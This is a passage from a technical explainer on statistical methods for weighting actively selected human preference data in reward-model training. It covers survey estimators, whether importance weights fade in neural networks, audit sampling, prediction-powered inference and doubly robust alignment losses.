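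Datta and Polson compared several estimators on this problem, with 1,000 groups and 100 draws. One was a Bayesian estimator that treats the groups as interchangeable and ignores the probabilities. When the probabilities were unrelated to the success rates, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, its mean squared error was 0.0048, compared with 0.0096 for the Hájek estimator and 0.0227 for the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. In a second test, groups with higher success rates were also more likely to yield an observation. The Bayesian estimator was then biased upwards, and by their formula it would converge to about 0.55 instead of 0.50 as the data grew. The Hájek estimator did not have this bias. A version of the Hájek estimator that averages the probabilities within bins had the lowest error.

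Active selection of preference data resembles the second test more than the first. The entropy rule favours contested prompts because their win rates differ from those of everyday prompts, so the selection probabilities are related to the answers by design. Ignoring the probabilities would repeat the 35-point error of the unweighted sample. Basu's story is instead a reason to divide by the sum of the weights and to keep the selection probabilities from becoming tiny.

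## Whether weights change a neural reward model

In the everyday/contested example, inverse weighting restored the right reward because a model with one parameter must get some comparisons wrong, and the weighted loss determines which ones. A neural reward model with billions of parameters may be able to fit every label it trains on. Researchers disagree about whether weighting the loss changes what such a network learns, and whether any change is an improvement.

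### When a network can fit every label

Let $m_i$ be the score of the preferred response in comparison $i$ minus the score of the rejected one, and $w_i$ the comparison's weight. The weighted Bradley-Terry loss is

$$\sum_i w_i\ln\big(1+e^{-m_i}\big).$$

The training data are separable if some setting of the model makes every $m_i$ positive. Scaling up the model's scores then lowers the loss on every comparison at once, so there is no trade-off between comparisons and the loss has no finite minimum.

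When $m_i$ is large, the loss on comparison $i$ is close to $w_ie^{-m_i}$, which equals $e^{-(m_i-\ln w_i)}$. Weighting a comparison therefore has the same effect as subtracting $\ln w_i$ from its score difference. Weights of 18 for everyday comparisons and 2 for contested ones subtract 2.9 and 0.7. In the simplest case, gradient descent adjusts each score difference separately, starting from zero. The differences then reach 5.2 and 2.9 after 10 units of training time, and 12.1 and 9.9 after 10,000. The gap stays near 2.2 while both differences keep growing, so the relative effect of the weights shrinks.

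For linear classifiers on separable data, earlier theory shows that gradient descent approaches the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training points. That boundary depends on where the points are, not on how much weight each one gets.

Preference data can be separable even on questions that divide people. If every prompt appears only once, a large network can memorise that one annotator wanted caution on one abortion prompt and another wanted directness on the next. Only repeated labels prevent this, because no network can fit opposite labels for the same comparison. Filters that drop such disagreements therefore make the data easier to separate.

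### From image classifiers to language models

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the effect of weights also fades in ordinary nonlinear networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 pictures of each, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the networks called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that number no longer tracked the weights. On an average test picture, 82% of the 17 differently weighted networks agreed, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random seed. The 82% is slightly inflated because it uses majority votes over nine runs, which vary less than single runs. The effect of the weights also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether two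 sentences mean the same thing.

A penalty on large parameters (L2 regularisation) restored part of the weights' effect, because it stops the scores from growing without limit and so forces the model to trade errors off against each other again. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not restore the effect. Byrd and Lipton find the result with L2 regularisation as troubling as the fading of the weights' effect. If the size of the penalty controls how much a weight of 18 counts, a developer has to tune the penalty to get the intended weighting, and sampling theory provides no method for doing so.

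Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a formal account of the fading in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that when training stops after finitely many steps, the benefit depends both on how the weights change the margins and on how closely they match the training data to the target.

These experiments weighted examples by their class, whereas an acquisition rule mostly changes the mix of prompts. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) tested both situations. In the cat-and-dog test, the weights again lost their influence, after about 230 passes. Vo then trained a network to separate animals from vehicles and changed the ratio of cats to dogs within the animals. Weighting made no difference, but accuracy on new pictures was about 50%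 for every method, including training without any shift. A classifier that doesn't generalize can't show whether weights help, so the case closest to prompt selection remains almost untested.

Weights still have an effect when the trainable part of the model is small. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) notes earlier findings that weighting affects larger models less, and studies freezing a network and retraining only its last layer. The number of labels is then comparable to the number of trainable parameters, and the layer generally can't fit every noisy label. For a reward model, retraining only the last layer means fitting a linear Bradley-Terry model on fixed features, so the earlier results on weighting apply directly.

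### How long reward models train

In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) explain why weights matter at the start of training. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to separate the common digits from each other by step 40, common from rare by step 150, and the two rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it learned all three distinctions by step 70.

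In a simplified mathematical model, the time needed to learn to distinguish two equally common classes is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples in each. Rare classes with a tenth as many examples therefore take about three times as long. Weighting each class in proportion to one over the square root of its frequency makes the times equal, but training reaches the same solution with or without the weights. The model uses squared loss and lets every example's features adjust freely, so the exact exponent may not carry over to reward models.

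Reward model training often stops early by this standard. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, for example, Driss, Frick and colleagues trained reward models of up to 7 billion parameters for a single pass, so each comparison was new to the model and its label could not yet have been memorised. Preference labels are also noisy. Even a reward model that predicted the true win rates in the everyday/contested pool would have an average loss of 0.51 on new comparisons, well above the zero that separability allows.

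Byrd and Lipton trained for 1,000 passes, so their results are a poor guide to a reward model trained for one or two, and weights probably change what such a model learns. This is an inference from training practice, but a developer can check it. If the finished model ranks nearly all its training comparisons as labelled, including those on which people usually disagree, it has memorised labels and the weights have lost much of their effect.

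### Does correcting the selection help?

Corrective weights can change a model without improving it. Farquhar and colleagues trained models on actively selected data with and without their weights (LURE). For linear regression on curved toy data, the weighted fit came close to the line they would have got from labelling the whole pool. For Bayesian neural networks with about 80,000 parameters, trained to classify handwritten digits, the weights slightly raised the test loss and lowered accuracy by a little more. On clothing images, on a balanced set of digits and with a different kind of Bayesian network, weighted training did about as well as unweighted training or slightly worse.

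Their explanation is that selecting hard items inflates the loss estimate, which partly cancels the underestimate from overfitting. Suppose the true loss is 0.60, selection adds 0.15 and overfitting subtracts 0.12. The unweighted training loss is then 0.63, close to the true value. Removing only the selection error lowers it to 0.48. In linear regression, the overfitting error was small compared with the selection error, so correcting the selection error helped. In the networks, the two errors were similar in size on digits, and the overfitting error was much larger on clothing.

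This account is incomplete, because a loss that is too high by the same amount for every candidate model still has its minimum in the same place. Correcting its level therefore need not produce a better model. Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, tested the account on networks that average over several depths and prefer shallow ones when data are scarce. These networks overfit less than those with dropout, and Murray and colleagues judged that for at least some datasets the selection error was larger than the error from overfitting. On this account, correction should then have helped, but it left the test loss on their regression problems practically unchanged.

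Murray and colleagues argue that the two errors cannot cancel, because a model's expected squared error is its squared bias plus its variance, and both terms are positive. They suggest that a flexible network gains little from removing the selection bias and loses about as much to the variance that the weights add. This explanation is also only a hypothesis, and neither group used preference data.

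Farquhar and colleagues offer rules of thumb for when to correct, which do not depend much on who is right about the cause:

- Correction helps more when the rule's selection probabilities are close to proportional to the losses.
- It helps more when the model overfits little.
- It has more effect on very unbalanced data, where selection over-represents unusual items most.
- It matters less when the pool itself is a poor match for the conditions of use, since that mismatch is then the bigger error.
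- It costs little and usually helps when the labels serve to evaluate a finished model.

A reward model trained for one pass on mostly contested prompts is a good candidate under the second and third rules. If the pool consists of two-year-old logs, the fourth rule suggests replacing the pool first.

### Reweighting for changed responses

The most direct test of probability-based weights on a reward model addresses a different shift. During reinforcement learning, the assistant's responses drift away from those that people compared, so the reward model has to score responses unlike its training data. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama retrain the reward model on the old labels, weighted to resemble the assistant's current output. With $\pi_0$ for the starting assistant and $\pi_t$ for the current one, the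 weight of a comparison is

$$w=\frac{\pi_t(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_t(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}.$$

The probability of the prompt appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so these weights do nothing about prompt selection.

The method was tested on summaries of Reddit posts, with a large reward model in place of human judges. Summaries written by a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary reinforcement learning and 73.6% after three rounds of the new method, averaged over three seeds. Results also improved for larger models and when GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the labels and judged the summaries.

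It is doubtful how much of this came from the weights. The ratio for a whole response is a product over its tokens. If two responses have 100 tokens each, and the current assistant gives each token $e$ times its old probability, $w$ is $e^{200}$, or about $7\times10^{86}$. A single comparison like this would outweigh the rest of the dataset. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the ratio to the power 0.001:

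$$\big(e^{200}\big)^{0.001}=e^{0.2}\approx1.22.$$

An exponent of 0.001 turns a ratio of $e^{-200}$ into 0.82. The paper describes the result as roughly the geometric mean of the ratios per token, but for two responses of about 100 tokens each, that mean would require an exponent of 0.005. The main experiments also put a mixture of 90% old and 10% current probability in the denominator, which caps the ratio at 10 before the exponent applies, so the largest possible weight was $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002.

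Ackermann and colleagues also changed the reinforcement learning. The usual penalty keeps the assistant close to its starting model, but theirs keeps it close to the previous round's version. The table shows the effects of the two changes separately, based on one seed.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 59.6% |
| New penalty, original reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
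| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

The new penalty alone produced about two thirds of the gain. The remaining 4.2 points are not much larger than the variation between seeds, and some of them may come from retraining itself, because no run retrained the reward model with equal weights. Raising the exponent to 0.03 would turn the ratio of $e^{200}$ into a weight of about 400, yet the win rate in a two-round test was 72.2%, compared with 74.3% for an exponent of 0.001. If the weights produced most of the remaining gain, such a large change in them should have had a larger effect. The method looks useful, but its results are weak evidence that importance weights improve a reward model.

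### Weights learned from their effect

Two methods from 2026 measure how each comparison affects the reward model and choose weights that produce a desired result.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, set out to make a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reward model less fond of long, heavily formatted answers. They used RM-Bench, a benchmark that rewrites the same answers in plainer and fancier styles. In its Easy comparisons the better answer also has the fancier style, and in its Hard ones the worse answer does. They sampled many slightly altered copies of the trained reward model and calculated, for each training comparison $j$ and each part of the benchmark,

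$$\chi_j=-\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi,\;\ell_j-\bar\ell\,\big],$$

where $\phi$ is a copy's loss on that part, $\ell_j$ its loss on comparison $j$ and $\bar\ell$ its average training loss. This is the comparison's susceptibility. If copies that do unusually well on comparison $j$ also do well on the Hard part, $\chi_j$ is negative, and giving $j$ more weight should lower the Hard loss. They then solved for the smallest change in the weights that would raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss, and retrained the model on 74,508 reweighted comparisons. A second version set separate targets for five kinds of prompt.

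| | Unweighted | Three targets | Fifteen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |
| Training labels reversed | none | 5.3% | 18.1% |

With three targets, the model gained 14.2 points on Hard comparisons and lost 14.0 on Easy ones. The weights moved errors around far more than they removed them, as they also do in a misspecified model. One severe side effect was a 44-point fall in accuracy in the Easy part on safe requests that the model should answer. Wang and colleagues traced that drop to 2,112 training comparisons in which annotators had rejected a short refusal in favour of a much longer answer. The method had cut the average weight of these comparisons to 0.27. Setting their weights back to 1 reversed about two thirds of the drop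 and kept the gain on Hard comparisons.

The last row of the table makes the result harder to interpret as evidence about weighting. Some of the calculated weights were negative, and for those comparisons Wang and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses. Reversed labels change what a network learns even if it trains until it fits every label, so part of the effect may not fade in the way Byrd and Lipton found. Reversal is also hard to justify if the aim is to represent what people prefer, because it replaces an annotator's answer with its opposite.

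The weights transferred well to Gemma models of 2 and 27 billion parameters, with Hard gains of 16.0 and 13.6 points, but the gain on Llama 3.1 8B was only 2.8. Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours.

Driss and colleagues calculate the effect of each weight by differentiating through training. The developer supplies a small set of trusted comparisons from the target domain. The method first trains a reward model with equal weights, then calculates how slightly increasing each training comparison's weight would change the loss on the trusted set, adjusts the weights and repeats. Weights cannot fall below zero, so the method never reverses a label. Calculating the effects over only one training step worked much worse than calculating them over long stretches of training.

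They applied this to 155,577 comparisons from Chatbot Arena users, with about 6,800 science, mathematics and coding comparisons as the trusted set. Weighting reduced the loss on separate comparisons of the same kind from 0.663 to 0.557. A model that always predicts 50% would score 0.693, so the unweighted reward model had barely learned anything useful for that domain. In another test, they used most of the trusted comparisons for ordinary training and only 250 to set the weights. This gave a lower test loss than training directly on all the trusted comparisons.

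Weights learned on a model with half a billion parameters also improved larger models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion, each trained for one pass. A simple rule that predicts a comparison's weight from its text embedding worked on new data too. These results are the best evidence that ordinary positive weights can change, and improve, a reward model trained in the usual way.

Neither method corrects for selection the way a survey weight does. Both sets of weights depend on the labels as well as the prompts, and they are tuned to whatever the benchmark or trusted set contains. If the trusted set were a random sample of the target population, the method of Driss and colleagues would have the same goal as inverse weighting, without requiring the developer to know any selection probabilities. Nobody seems to have compared the two on actively selected preferences.

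### Evaluation and audit samples

The dispute over weights applies only to training. In evaluation, the reward model is fixed, and the developer wants to estimate its average loss or accuracy over the target population. The effect of the weights can't fade with more training, and there is no overfitting bias to offset the selection bias, provided the test labels played no part in building the model. They must not have been used by an acquisition rule to choose later comparisons or to guide any round of retraining. If the test labels were actively selected and the selection probabilities were recorded, the LURE weights give an unbiased estimate of the average loss or accuracy.

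The simplest option is an audit sample, which the developer draws uniformly at random from the target population and never trains on. Every comparison in it has equal weight, so a mistake in the recorded probabilities can't distort the result. If the reward model agrees with the human label on 70% of 500 such comparisons, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{500}}\approx0.020,$$

or about 2 points, for a 95% interval of roughly 66% to 74%. A type of prompt that makes up a tenth of the population supplies only about 50 of the 500 comparisons. At the same accuracy, its standard error is 6.5 points and the interval runs from about 57% to 83%. The audit would catch a reward model that performs at chance on contested prompts, but it could easily miss a drop of 10 points.

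A developer who can identify contested prompts in advance can sample more of them and weight the overall figure to correct for the oversampling. The table gives standard errors in percentage points for 500 audit labels, assuming 70% accuracy on both contested and uncontested prompts.

| Audit sample | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on contested prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, about 50 contested | 2.0 | 6.5 |
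| Half contested, weighted | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Four fifths contested, weighted | 4.1 | 2.3 |

The half-and-half audit is slightly less precise overall but gives a much better estimate on contested prompts. A uniform sample still has the advantage of covering types of prompt nobody thought to list.

An audit can also show whether weighting helped a particular reward model. The developer trains one version with weights and one without, then tests both on the same comparisons. If the two versions pick different winners in 10% of the 500 comparisons, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is at most $\sqrt{0.10/500}$, or 1.4 percentage points. If each version were tested on a separate sample of 500, the standard error would be 2.9 points. The developer should also compare the average loss, because accuracy does not reflect the size of the scores.

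The labels, like the comparisons, need to be protected from selection. Filtering the audit items by agreement would make both versions look better than they are. An audit sample also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Wang and colleagues consulted RewardBench 2 while choosing their settings, so they call it a validation benchmark rather than a held-out test. A developer who tries twenty weightings on one audit sample and keeps the best needs a newly drawn sample to measure how good it is.

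## Using predicted labels to reduce variance

In the lopsided sample of 1,000 labels, nearly all the variance of the weighted win rate comes from the 200 everyday comparisons. An AI judge could label the whole pool cheaply, but its labels may be systematically wrong. Survey statisticians handle this situation by predicting everyone's answer, then using a small set of careful measurements to correct the predictions.

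### The difference estimator

Let $\hat y_i$ be the predicted label for comparison $i$. The difference estimator of the pool average is

$$\hat\mu_D=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i+\frac1N\sum_{i\in S}\frac{y_i-\hat y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

The first term averages the predictions over the whole pool. The second adds the weighted average error on the human-labelled comparisons. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) traces the formula to survey work by Cassel and colleagues in 1976. Many machine-learning researchers know it from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which identifies its estimate of a mean as the difference estimator.

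The earlier judge's win rates for the direct answer were 10 points too high on both kinds of prompt, so the weighted estimate was 85%. The difference estimator measures this error on the human-labelled comparisons and subtracts it, which gives the correct 75%.

The estimator is unbiased for any predictions that do not depend on the sample, as long as the inclusion probabilities are known and positive. The expected value of the second term is the pool average of $y_i-\hat y_i$, so adding the pool average of $\hat y_i$ gives the pool average of $y_i$. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) also describes the estimator as unbiased "regardless of the quality" of the predictor.

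The weights are essential when the labels come from active selection. The other judge in the earlier example had win rates of 82% and 12%, and its errors cancelled over the pool, so its overall estimate of 75% was correct. In the lopsided sample, the unweighted average error is $0.2\times(-0.02)+0.8\times0.18=0.14$, and adding it would raise the estimate to 89%. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) describes a survey-weighted version of prediction-powered inference for samples with unequal weights.

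### How much the variance falls

If a separate coin flip decides whether to label each item, the variance is

$$\frac1{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac1{\pi_i}-1\right)(y_i-\hat y_i)^2.$$

The variance of the Horvitz-Thompson estimator has the same formula with $y_i^2$ in place of the squared error, so good predictions shrink every term. Pohjankukka and Heikkonen (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Optimization with Model-Assisted Sampling*, give the general version, which uses joint inclusion probabilities. They apply it to training gradients by predicting the gradient of each example outside the current batch. They report gains in 71–86% of their experiments.

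Now suppose a judge errs on 10% of comparisons of each kind, equally often in each direction. The error $y_i-\hat y_i$ is then 1 for 5% of comparisons, −1 for another 5% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.10, compared with 0.16 and 0.21 for the answers themselves. For the lopsided sample, the variance of the win rate becomes

$$\frac{0.9^2\times0.10}{200}+\frac{0.1^2\times0.10}{800}=0.00041,$$

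down from 0.00065. The 1,000 labels are now worth about 460 random ones instead of 288, although Kish's formula still gives 246 because the weights haven't changed. The variance is still twice that of a simple random sample with no judge at all, so the predictions only partly make up for the poor allocation of labels.

Bad predictions add variance. A judge that picked the direct answer on a random 80% of everyday prompts and a random 30% of contested ones would match the true win rates, but within each group its picks would be unrelated to the actual labels. Using its predictions would double the variance to 0.0013. The generalised regression estimator avoids this by multiplying every prediction by a coefficient $\beta$ estimated from the sample. For the random judge the best $\beta$ is 0, which gives the plain weighted average.

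For the judge with 10% errors, the best $\beta$ is 0.69. When this judge picks the direct answer in an everyday comparison, people agree 94% of the time. When it picks the cautious answer, people still prefer the direct answer 25% of the time. The gap is 69 percentage points, whereas taking the raw labels at face value would make it 100. Using 0.69 lowers the variance further, to 0.00034.

An error rate of 10% is optimistic for preferences, since Melo and colleagues put agreement between human labellers at 60% to 75%. Even the best possible judge can't remove the variance that comes from people disagreeing about the same comparison. If every everyday comparison splits people 80:20, the best prediction for each is 0.8, the error variance is still 0.16, and the estimate is no more precise than it would be without predictions. Predictions help to the extent that comparisons differ from one another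 in ways the judge can detect.

### Augmented weighting and double robustness

In causal inference and missing-data problems, the same formula is called augmented inverse-probability weighting. Researchers in those fields often have to estimate the probabilities. If they use $\tilde\pi_i$ where the true value is $\pi_i$, the expected error of the estimate is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\pi_i}{\tilde\pi_i}-1\right)(y_i-\hat y_i).$$

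Each term in the estimate's bias is an error in the probabilities multiplied by an error in the predictions. If all the weights are 20% too large and the judge's predictions are all 10 points too high, the estimate is off by only 2 points. An estimator is doubly robust if it converges to the right answer when either the probabilities or the predictions are correct. Predictions count as correct here if they are right on average among items with the same recorded features.

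A developer who recorded the inclusion probabilities already meets one of these conditions, so double robustness is more useful for an old dataset whose probabilities nobody kept. Comparisons that the acquisition rule could never select have an inclusion probability of zero, so the estimate uses the judge's predictions for them uncorrected. If the rule could never select an everyday prompt, the judge that is 10 points too high would give an estimate of 84% for the pool. Plain Horvitz-Thompson weighting would give 3%, because it counts every excluded comparison as a zero.

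Even with an excellent judge, averaging the predictions without using human labels can be risky. *Agnostic Model-Assisted Estimation with Machine Learning for Survey Data* (2026) explains the risk for flexible models. Any error in the predictions passes directly into the estimate, and large models may approach the truth slowly as data accumulate. With the correction term, a small change in the predictions doesn't change the expected estimate, so even a model that improves slowly can be used safely.

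### Keeping the judge away from the labels

The proof of unbiasedness assumes that the predictions are fixed before the sample is drawn. If the developer instead fine-tunes the judge on the 1,000 human labels until it reproduces them all, every measured error is zero, so the correction and the estimated variance are zero too. The estimate is then just the judge's average over the pool, and the zero variance makes it look certain when it is not. *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning* (2025) describes the same problem in official statistics, where a model trained on the full sample leaves no other units on which to measure its bias.

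The remedy is sample splitting. The developer fits one judge on half of the labels and measures its errors on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. This uses every label for both fitting and correction, but never corrects a judge with the labels it was fitted on.

### The same correction in the reward-model loss

A training loss can replace the label, as it did for inverse weighting. Let $\ell_i(r,y)$ be the Bradley-Terry loss of reward function $r$ on comparison $i$ if its label is $y$. The corrected loss is

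$$\hat L_D(r)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(r,\hat y_i)+\frac1N\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\ell_i(r,y_i)-\ell_i(r,\hat y_i)}{\pi_i}.$$

*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) uses this form for any convex loss and shows that it is unbiased for a fixed model. The one-weight reward model again learns a directness weight of 1.10 on average. With the 10%-error judge, the standard error of that weight is 0.11, compared with 0.14 from weighted human labels alone.

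*Doubly Robust Self-Training* (2023) shows why a simpler method fails, in which the model trains on human labels where these exist and on the judge's labels everywhere else. If people have labelled a tenth of a random pool, the judge's errors on the other nine tenths remain. The paper fixes this by weighting the correction terms by one over the number of human labels, instead of one over the number of all items. For a random sample, this gives the formula above.

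For a neural reward model, the formula has a less obvious problem. The Bradley-Terry loss can be written as $\ln(1+e^{m})-ym$, where $m$ is the score difference. The whole correction therefore amounts to training on the pool with adjusted labels,

$$\tilde y_i=\hat y_i+\frac{y_i-\hat y_i}{\pi_i}$$

for the human-labelled comparisons and $\tilde y_i=\hat y_i$ for the rest. Suppose the lopsided sample came from a pool of 10,000, so that each everyday comparison had a 1 in 45 chance of selection. If the judge chose the cautious answer and the person chose the direct one, the adjusted label is 45. In the opposite case it is −44.

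These labels are harmless when many comparisons share the same few parameters, because they average out. But on a comparison with a label of 45, the loss is $\ln(1+e^m)-45m$, which falls without limit as $m$ grows, whereas the ordinary loss never goes below zero. This happens because the judge's label has a weight of −44, so fitting that label worse lowers the loss. A network large enough to memorise individual comparisons could keep lowering the loss by exaggerating its scores on the few where the judge and the person disagreed. Training for a single pass or retraining only the last layer should reduce this danger, for the same reasons that these choices preserve the effect of ordinary weights.

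In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object instead that unbiased corrections have too much variance when human labels are scarce. They prove that every unbiased correction of this type has a minimum variance set by the number of human labels, no matter how many labels the judge adds. In the win-rate example, the minimum is the 0.00034 reached with $\beta=0.69$, and only a judge with perfectly predictable errors could remove it.

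Their method therefore applies only part of the correction. If the judge's average error is $B$, the fully corrected estimate has variance $V$, and a fraction $a$ of the correction is applied, the mean squared error with a very large pool is

$$(1-a)^2B^2+a^2V,\qquad\text{which is smallest at}\quad a=\frac{B^2}{B^2+V}.$$

With a variance of 0.00034 and a judge that is off by 2 points on average, the best $a$ is 0.54, and the mean squared error falls to 0.00018. If the judge is off by 10 points, the best $a$ is 0.97. ABC-Align applies this reasoning to gradients and adjusts the fraction during training. Frankel and colleagues report that it outperformed the unbiased methods in tests on reward models and on language models of up to 3 billion parameters.

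$B$ is hard to know. In the lopsided sample, the human labels measure the judge's average error with a standard error of 2 points, so they can barely distinguish a judge that is off by 2 points from a perfect one. The theory also assumes that the human-labelled comparisons are a random sample, so an actively selected set would need inverse weights.

### Choosing labels to correct the judge

Once predictions are available, the best comparisons to label are those the predictions are likely to get wrong. Zrnic and Candès prove that the variance is lowest when the chance of labelling an item is proportional to its root-mean-square prediction error. If the judge errs on 10% of both everyday and contested prompts, the developer should sample both kinds at the same rate, even though people disagree more about the contested ones. With 900 everyday and 100 contested labels, the variance of the win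 rate is 0.0001, a quarter of its value in the lopsided sample.

Active statistical inference estimates the likely error of each prediction and converts it into a probability of labelling that item. It then mixes in some uniform sampling and uses the resulting probability to decide at random whether to label the item. For numerical answers, a second model predicts the size of the error. For yes-or-no answers, the method uses the model's own estimate of the chance that it is wrong. The table shows how many labels the method saved at equal precision. The middle column compares it with random sampling without predictions, and the right-hand column with random sampling that uses the same predictions.

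| Quantity estimated | Saving over random labels alone | Saving over random labels with predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Biden's messaging after the 2020 election | over 85% | about 25% |
| Approval of Trump's messaging | over 70% | about 25% |
| Relation between age and income in California | about 80% | over 60% |
| Link between two properties of proteins | over 75% | 20–25% |

Confidence intervals had roughly their intended 90% coverage throughout. Based on the two figures for Biden's approval, predictions alone reduced the number of labels needed by about 80%, and choosing whom to ask added only about 5 percentage points to that reduction. Choosing which labels to collect helped much more in the income data. None of the four tasks involved preferences between AI responses, where predictions would probably be less accurate.

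### When the uncertainty estimates are bad

The method is vulnerable to confident mistakes. If the model assigns high confidence to a wrong prediction, the item is very unlikely to be selected, but gets a very large weight if it is. Zrnic and Candès trained a model on ten survey responses and found that active selection could then do worse than uniform sampling that used the same predictions. Retraining the model after every 100 new responses solved this, and the method then needed 30–35% fewer labels than uniform sampling.

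A hypothetical example shows how sensitive the result is to the accuracy of the judge's error estimates. The judge's estimated chance of error is 1% on half of the pool and 40% on the other half, and the developer has the budget to label a tenth of the pool. The last two columns give the variance relative to uniform sampling, first if both estimates are accurate and then if the judge is actually wrong on 10% of the half with the 1% estimate.

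| Labelling rule | Chance of labelling, confident half | Chance of labelling, unsure half | Variance, accurate reports | Variance, overconfident judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Proportional to reported error | 0.5% | 19.5% | 1.00 | 4.9 |
| Proportional to its square root | 2.7% | 17.3% | 0.62 | 1.2 |
| Half uniform, half proportional | 5.2% | 14.8% | 0.68 | 0.92 |

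For yes-or-no labels, sampling in proportion to the reported chance of error does not reduce variance compared with uniform sampling, even when the reports are accurate. The best sampling rate is proportional to the prediction's root-mean-square error, which is $\sqrt q$ when the error probability is $q$, so a rule proportional to $q$ samples the confident half too rarely. Mixing the rule with uniform sampling is therefore more than a precaution, since it provides the whole gain when the reports are accurate.

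*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) uses data to choose how much to mix the active rule with the uniform one. The developer first labels a small initial set, which counts towards the budget, and uses it to estimate the prediction errors. The method then picks the rule with the lowest estimated variance from a path between the active and uniform rules. Their preferred path is geometric, and its midpoint is the square-root rule in the table.

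The error estimates may be poor, and even then a sampling rule built from them will look optimal when judged by them. To guard against this, the method assumes the estimates are wrong in the most damaging way possible, up to a limit set by cross-validation. The larger this limit, the closer the chosen rule comes to uniform sampling.

Li and colleagues tested this on the election survey, the income data and three text-labelling tasks, in which GPT-4o judged the political leaning of articles, the politeness of requests and misinformation in headlines. GPT-4o's stated confidence was often too high, and ordinary active sampling frequently produced wide intervals. The robust version was essentially never worse than either uniform or ordinary active sampling, and was sometimes much better than both. However, its guarantee holds only for large samples, and Li and colleagues warn that a badly chosen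 limit can leave the rule too close to uniform sampling or too far from it.

### Methods that model how responses were generated

Several recent alignment methods described as "doubly robust" or "debiased" deal with how responses were generated, as the weights of Ackermann and colleagues do. They don't correct for which prompts were selected for labelling, though a developer could easily assume from the terms that they do. Let $g_0(y\mid x)$ be the chance that the language model that produced the training responses writes response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $g_1(y\mid x)$ be the same chance for the assistant in training.

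*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often people would prefer the assistant's responses to those of the original model. A preference model gives a first estimate, and the human labels correct it, with each prediction error weighted by $g_1/g_0$ for the responses involved. The corrected estimate converges to the true value if either $g_0$ or the preference model is correct. In a test on film reviews, where the true value was known to be 0.681, the error fell substantially with more data when at least one of the two was correct, but hardly fell after 800 comparisons when both were wrong.

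They then train the assistant to maximise this estimate. Its summaries of Reddit posts beat those from seven variants of DPO in 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons, with GPT-4o as judge.

Variance-reduced preference optimisation, from Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, is closer to the difference estimator and can train a reward model directly. It starts from the fact that a prompt usually has one labelled pair of responses, while the original model can generate any number of unlabelled pairs for it. The loss for each prompt has three parts:

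- the usual loss on the human-labelled pair;
- minus the loss on that same pair under labels predicted by a separate, more flexible preference model;
- plus the average loss on newly generated pairs under predicted labels.

If the new pairs come from the same distribution $g_0$ as the labelled pair, the predicted parts cancel on average. They remove the random variation that comes from which two responses the model happened to generate. Ye and colleagues prove that this lowers the variance when the main model is misspecified and makes no difference in large samples when it is correct, since a correct model has the same best fit whichever pairs it is trained on.

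On the Anthropic dialogue dataset, GPT judges preferred the method's responses to those of ordinary DPO in 78–81% of comparisons, and to those of the strongest rival in 53–64%. The gains were smaller on Reddit summaries, where the available model for $g_0$ was not the one that had produced the responses.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combines a large set of AI-labelled pairs with a small human-labelled set. Its loss subtracts the AI judge's error on the human-labelled pairs, weighted to correct for the two sets having responses from different language models. The theory assumes that both sets have the same distribution of prompts. The judges in the experiments were deliberately biased and agreed with the target labels only 63–67% of the time. For summaries and dialogue, another AI model supplied those target labels in place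 of people.

All three methods average over the prompts in the dataset without reweighting them. With the lopsided sample, contested prompts would still make up 80% of that average. A developer would have to multiply each prompt's contribution by its inverse-probability weight to restore the pool's proportions.

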